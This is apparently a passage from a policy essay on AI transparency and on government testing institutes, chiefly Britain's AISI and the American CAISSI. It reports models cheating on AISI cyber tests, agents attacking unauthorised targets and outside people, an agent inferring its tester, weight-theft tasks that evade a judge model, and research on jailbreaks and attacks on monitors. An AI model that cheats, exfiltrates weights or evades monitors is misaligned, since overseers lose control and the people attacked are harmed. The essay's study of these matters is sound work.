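They would have developers disclose how such models score on tests of AI research skills, how long the models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. Developers would also describe their monitoring, say whether they have tried to get a model to evade it, and list the uses they forbid.

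Publishing all of this in full would carry risks. Details of internal work could reveal business methods. A description of the monitors could help attackers evade them, and could also help the model evade them if its training data included the description. If a company announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, competitors might rush to do the same.

Charnock and colleagues would limit most of these risks by giving the public a summary and giving regulators or trusted assessors the details. A developer could tell the public that its models write code and generate training data, and tell the regulator which training systems the models work on and how much they do unsupervised. For some facts, delaying publication would be enough. The developer could tell regulators immediately which model family an internal model belongs to, and tell the public a little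 later.

This division makes sense for the workings of a monitor, but less so for the share of changes that a human reviews. Publishing that share would hardly help an attacker, and the public would learn a lot from it about who is in charge. Developers already publish facts about internal use when it suits them. For example, Anthropic reported that its staff found themselves four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview.

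The proposal cannot stop developers from fearing that a regulator will dislike what they disclose. Charnock and colleagues reply that finding worrying uses early is in the developer's own interest. That gives a company good reason to review its own practices but not to share the results, so detailed disclosure will probably have to be compulsory.

### Secret tests and voluntary promises

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a national policy could replace many of its disclosure requirements. Current federal policy on cyber risks is far less open. In August 2026, Semafor reported that the White House had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for testing frontier models' cyber risks but did not plan to publish the details. The government asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. People familiar with the plan told Politico that it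 would cover only top-tier American products and exempt cheaper ones.

AI safety advocates have criticised the secrecy of the government's model tests. Semafor's writer notes that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods, and that secrecy does not inspire confidence in the government's ability to evaluate the models well. But he also offers a defence, arguing that the science is too immature for the tests to certify a model as safe and that their real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. The government would want to keep that knowledge private because it could help with both cyberattack and defence.

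The comparison with medicines fails for the test questions, because a developer can train a model on published questions, while a drug cannot prepare for a clinical trial. The comparison works much better for the rules of the process. The government could disclose which models it tests, what kinds of ability it looks for, who reviews the results and what happens when a model does badly, without revealing how to attack anything. The case for secrecy also depends on the tests being used only to gather intelligence. If officials or companies cite the tests as evidence that a model is safe to release, the public needs to know what the tests measured.

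An exemption for cheaper models would be hard to justify on security grounds. Open-weight models catch up so quickly that an ability the government considered worth testing in an expensive model could appear in an exempt one later the same year.

The White House accord on AI, which OpenAI cited when it announced its embedded assessments, is voluntary, so a company that breaks it does not face the penalties of the state laws. The main deterrent is the reaction of customers, journalists and legislators, so the accord depends heavily on publicity. Suppose a company submits a model for testing, the tests show the model can break into hospital networks, and the company releases it on the thirty-first day without fixing its safeguards. If both the test and the result are secret, a hospital would have no way to know that it should prepare.

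## How research centres have combined the three goals

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies safety, security and transparency in one organisation. It tests AI models before release and publishes many of the results. The United States has a much smaller centre, which stopped publishing its assessments in 2026, and some universities have also set up centres. Researchers in the same centre do not necessarily work together, so a useful account of each centre covers what its teams do jointly, who gives them access to models, and what they can publish.

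### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI is a taxpayer-funded directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), so AISI receives roughly $80 million a year.

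The AI Security Institute (AISI) competes with AI companies for staff. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, offers salaries between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, more than half of the salary is a "technical allowance" added to base pay. Companies still pay more, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

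In May 2025 AISI set out its plans in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it also develops and tests ways to reduce them. The agenda covers six kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks
- dual-use science, meaning scientific skills that have good uses but could also help someone cause great harm
- other crime
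- autonomous systems that act harmfully without human oversight
- manipulation and deception of people
- effects on the economy and society as AI spreads

AISI chose these risks because they could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. A fault that caused wrong doses at one hospital would not qualify, but the same fault at thousands of hospitals might.

To measure the risk that models will help people commit crimes, AISI and other government bodies wrote questions that ask for technical help, such as how to embezzle money without the auditors noticing. They reworded the questions to make a large set and put them to a range of models. Another model then marked each reply as a refusal, unsubstantial help or substantial help.

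AISI acknowledges that these tests covered only text, and only one question at a time, so they provide little evidence of how well a model withstands a determined attacker.

AISI goes further with cyberattacks, for which it had built more than 80 automated tests by the time it published the agenda. It can run these tests quickly before a model's release, but they often underestimate what a model can do. Specialists in hacking and AI then work with the model to see how much useful help it gives them.

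### The change of name

AISI began as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected to leaving out bias.

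AISI's work extends beyond security, despite its new name. The agenda, which appeared three months after the change, still included autonomous systems that cause harm with no attacker involved. The AI Security Institute's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes later safety and social research on whether chatbots misinform voters, whether they flatter their users, and how much AI raises productivity at work.

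The objection about bias was fair, though, because bias is not one of the six risks. If a hospital's assistant consistently gave worse advice about women than about men, many patients could suffer without any attack or catastrophe. AISI might study this as an effect on society, but the government had told it to concentrate on other problems.

### Separate teams and shared projects

AISI files its research under headings such as Red Team, Control, Model Transparency, Human Influence and Chem-Bio, which do not match the three goals one to one. The Red Team published an automated way to produce jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems, which is security research. It also tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research, which is alignment research. Control researchers look for ways to limit the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned.

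The Model Transparency team, led by Joseph Bloom, studies why models are becoming harder to oversee, and its work includes the monitorability findings described earlier. "Transparency" in the team's name means insight into the model. The team also reviews developers' risk assessments and safety cases, but for AISI and the developers rather than for a public index. It can read reasoning text from several companies, so it can compare their models in a way few outsiders can.

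AISI pays other researchers to do much of the alignment work. Its Alignment Project chose its first 60 projects in February 2026, when contributions from AISI and its partners had reached £27 million. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its scarcest resource. Grants may spare those staff some work, but someone at AISI still has to judge the proposals and read the results.

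Some projects combine the three goals. RepliBench, a set of 50 tasks, measures whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model has to steal a model's weights while completing a legitimate job, without being noticed by a second model acting as a judge. Stealing weights is a security problem, and it is also a safety problem when an AI system does it. Transparency matters too, because the judge's success depends on how much it can tell from the model's behaviour.

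The agenda also included plans for tests in which a model tries to insert weaknesses into a developer's code, unnoticed by human reviewers, to make the weights easier to steal. The researchers on autonomous systems planned to work with AISI's cyber team on a related test, in which a model attacks a developer's systems to steal the weights. In July 2026 AISI described early lessons from its attacks on the monitors that leading AI companies use internally.

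Research on one goal has also produced findings about another. AISI's cyber tests are meant to measure hacking skill, but in July 2026 it reported finding models cheating in all of them. Cheating is a safety problem in itself, and it also distorts the measurement, since a model that finds the answer in a file may appear to be a better hacker than it is.

AISI had all this expertise in one organisation but still had an incident of its own in July 2026. In March it had published a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox. In April it reported that an agent in one of its own sandboxes had worked out that it was at AISI, despite countermeasures, and inferred who was operating it. On 7 July it described using AI models to search its research platform for configuration errors. Less than three weeks later, its agents attacked people outside the organisation. AISI had deliberately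 given the agents internet access, so finding an accidental opening would not have prevented the attacks.

### Open tools and closed tests

AISI publishes much of its software. Inspect, released in April 2024, is a framework for building and running tests. Researchers can use it to prompt a model, let it use tools, hold a longer conversation with it and have another model grade the result. AISI has added collections of ready-made tests, software for isolating agents, and ControlArena, a library for control experiments.

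Two other tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, help researchers read the records of what an agent did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, explains why reading these records matters with the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers who check only whether it made the right booking can miss a huge mistake it made on the way. Similarly, an agent in a hospital might open the files of 50 other patients before ordering the right medicine, and it would still pass a test that checked only the final order.

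Publishing the framework but keeping some tests private is like using a public cipher with a secret key, though outsiders still have to trust AISI's choice of questions.

AISI also says that it cannot publish all of its methods and research aims because the work is sensitive. Its 2025 agenda gave no details about dual-use science, but by October 2026 AISI was publishing some results on biology. In one study, it found that leaving dangerous data out of the training material for open-weight protein models was effective, but that further training could undo the effect. In a second study, it examined whether AI coding agents can rebuild a biological AI tool from the published paper about it. If they can reliably do this, restricting access to the tool gives little protection once the paper is out.

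Timing also limits what the public learns. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, but TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI published its findings two weeks after OpenAI released the model. The prime minister saw them before the public did. OpenAI said that the released version had stricter safeguards against cyber misuse than the one AISI tested. A hospital that chose the model on the day of its release could not consult AISI's findings, even though a short statement that the model had passed AISI's hardest test would hardly have helped an attacker.

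### Access that depends on goodwill

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power. Developers cooperate voluntarily. AISI has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it also works with Anthropic and OpenAI.

This arrangement came close to failing in September 2026, when the White House asked for American agencies to test new models first. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An American official defended the request, saying the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before it shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.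 Britain said publicly that AISI continued to work closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying that the model was available only to certain US organisations. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, admitted in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI lacked access to the model, but pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

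The American argument has some merit, because a short head start would give Americans time to use a model to find and repair weaknesses in their computer systems. But ITPro reports that the request applied to models the companies had launched on 22 September, two days before the news broke. Keeping a model from AISI's specialists does little for security when customers can already use it. The US government is also one of the main recipients of AISI's findings, so the delay deprived it of a second opinion from an institute with about eight times the budget of its own centre.

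The United States withdrew the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) repeats a Telegraph report that developers could again share models with AISI without coming into conflict with the administration. NDTV Profit adds that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for the change and credited a summit with King Charles for helping to secure it. AISI needed lobbying and diplomacy to regain access, so it does not have a dependable right to test the models.

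Even a short interruption can make pre-release testing less useful. If a developer normally gives AISI a model 21 days before release, a 17-day delay leaves four days, which may be enough for automated tests but not for specialists to explore what the model can do or for the developer to fix what they find.

Dependence on goodwill could also make AISI reluctant to publish bad news. The public record is somewhat reassuring. On 28 September, while the American request was still in force, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorised targets in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI nevertheless gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. But outsiders cannot tell whether AISI softened or left out other criticism.

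A British law would solve only part of the problem. It could require a company to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but it would have little force over a model offered only to Americans.

### The American centre

The American centre also began as an AI Safety Institute, under President Biden, and the two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. Later that year they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Early in President Trump's second term, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with "Super Intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI.

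Neither of the newer names mentions safety or security, although the centre's main work is to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its troubles in 2026 came from changes in who ran it and who controlled its publications:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The White House asks the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his starting |
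| 5 May | The Commerce Department announces that Google, Microsoft and xAI will submit new models for testing before release |
| By 11 May | The announcement disappears from the department's website |
| June | Officials tell the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models |
| August | Members of Congress ask why the public reports have stopped |
| November | The Associated Press reports that the centre has no permanent leader and that officials have asked its staff to report informally to a White House office |

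The second director lasted only a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now also runs the centre. When Reuters published *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), it could not establish why the announcement had disappeared. A Wall Street Journal report, carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, later said White House officials had ordered its removal.

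According to the same report, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. The centre continued to test models internally. Some officials objected that the order assigned a new group to do work that the centre already did.

The White House has replied without explaining the silence. In June a spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. In November it did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers.

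Security does not require withholding everything, since AISI regularly publishes how far a model got in a simulated attack without publishing the attack. The deleted announcement would have helped an attacker even less, since it was about which companies had agreed to testing.

The US government's rules for testing AI are also hard to obtain. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the government's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents.

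The centre "has stopped publishing its research", according to the Associated Press, although its partners have published some joint work. AISI released the two centres' assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, after the order to stop. Scale AI later published DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it developed with the American centre. Neither publication replaces a public assessment of a new American model.

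Critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think closeness to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes CAISSI as an independent division of the Commerce Department, whereas AISI is an ordinary part of a ministry and advertises its direct lines to the prime minister's office. AISI is therefore hardly less political in its formal structure. The practical difference is that AISI still publishes, so outsiders can notice if its conclusions suddenly become milder.

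Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asks what government testing is for if companies also hire their own evaluators. A government centre can use secret intelligence about attackers, and a developer cannot end the centre's funding. The public gains little from these advantages if the government keeps the centre's findings to itself.

### Networks and universities

Ten other countries have set up organisations similar to AISI, often with British help. Government institutes also work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began as a group of AI safety institutes. Its members work on shared problems but do not share staff. In a joint exercise in 2025, they tested how AI agents handle fraud, cybersecurity threats and sensitive information, covering both safety and security. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common methods.

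A network of institutes can find weaknesses in a test that a single institute would miss. If several institutes run the same test on the same model and get different scores, the score depends on something other than the model. However, members have to agree on methods, and each still needs developers to grant it access.

The European Union has funded a similarly organised research network, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA). Its member universities, institutes and companies work on common challenges, including how to certify that a system is robust and how to keep humans meaningfully in charge. Organising work by challenge rather than by department makes it harder for safety and security researchers to ignore each other.

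Universities depend less on governments for permission to publish. Binghamton University's *New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* describes a centre funded by the largest academic gift in the university's history. The centre is meant to serve the whole State University of New York, and its researchers will use Empire AI, a state-led computing consortium. The centre's main aims include developing new techniques for the safety and security of AI systems.

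Binghamton also promises "transparent" research, but the word describes how its researchers will work. A centre can publish every experiment it runs and still study systems whose developers disclose nothing. Binghamton has not yet announced joint projects that would show whether its safety and security researchers will work on the same problems.

A university with enough computing power can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but it has only an ordinary customer's access to a closed model unless the developer grants more. Some questions need less access. TRAILS, an institute led by the University of Maryland, studies how people affected by AI can take part in designing and governing it. Researchers can, for example, ask nurses on a hospital ward what they need to know about an AI assistant without seeing its weights.

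The table compares the two government centres with Binghamton's.

| | AISI | CAISSI | Binghamton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Help governments understand the risks of advanced AI, and test ways to reduce them | Assess new AI models for the US government | Advance AI for the public good, including its safety and security |
| Organisation | Specialist teams with some joint projects | A small division of the Commerce Department | A research hub for a state university system |
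| Who pays | British taxpayers, roughly $80 million a year | American taxpayers, $10 million a year | A donor, with computing from a state-led consortium |
| Access to closed models | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, often before release | Ordinary customer access unless a developer agrees to more |
| Publication | Many results and tools, but not its full methods | No new assessments of its own since officials intervened | Promises transparent research |

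### Signs that the centres work

Most of the evidence concerns AISI, and much of it comes from AISI or its parent department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute "highly effective". They cite the department's annual report, which says that AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. That count would be more informative if readers knew how serious the flaws were, whether the developers fixed them, and whether their own staff would have found them anyway.

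The spread of Inspect is better evidence because national institutes, including the American one, and independent evaluators chose it when they could have built or bought something else. Their use of it shows that AISI has made testing cheaper and results easier to compare, though people can still use it to run bad tests.

AISI's findings also reach people who can act on them. After GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to disconnect any system that does not need the internet. It also warned that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. A hospital could follow that advice without knowing how the models had carried out the attack. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described the results as a minimum estimate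 of the models' abilities, which would give the hospital another reason to act promptly.

The findings also got political attention. On 30 November, the day AISI posted de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), Burnham said that AI had reached a "tipping point" and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 next year. He had already seen the test results, which suggests that AISI has influence, but the speech did not itself improve the security of systems such as hospital networks.

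The American centre's silence shows roughly what publication contributes. In the months after officials told it to stop publishing, the public learned from AISI that GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorised targets in simulations and that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The American centre may have known as much or more, but hospitals, journalists and other researchers could not use what it knew.

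Nobody has shown that a combined institute does better than separate ones would. RepliBench and the tests of developers' monitors needed several kinds of expertise, which favours a combined institute, but separate organisations can also cooperate, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. AISI could make its value easier to judge by publishing a ledger of the flaws it reports, with the date of each report and whether the developer has fixed the flaw, as Anthropic does for software. It could leave out the details of any flaw that attackers could still exploit.
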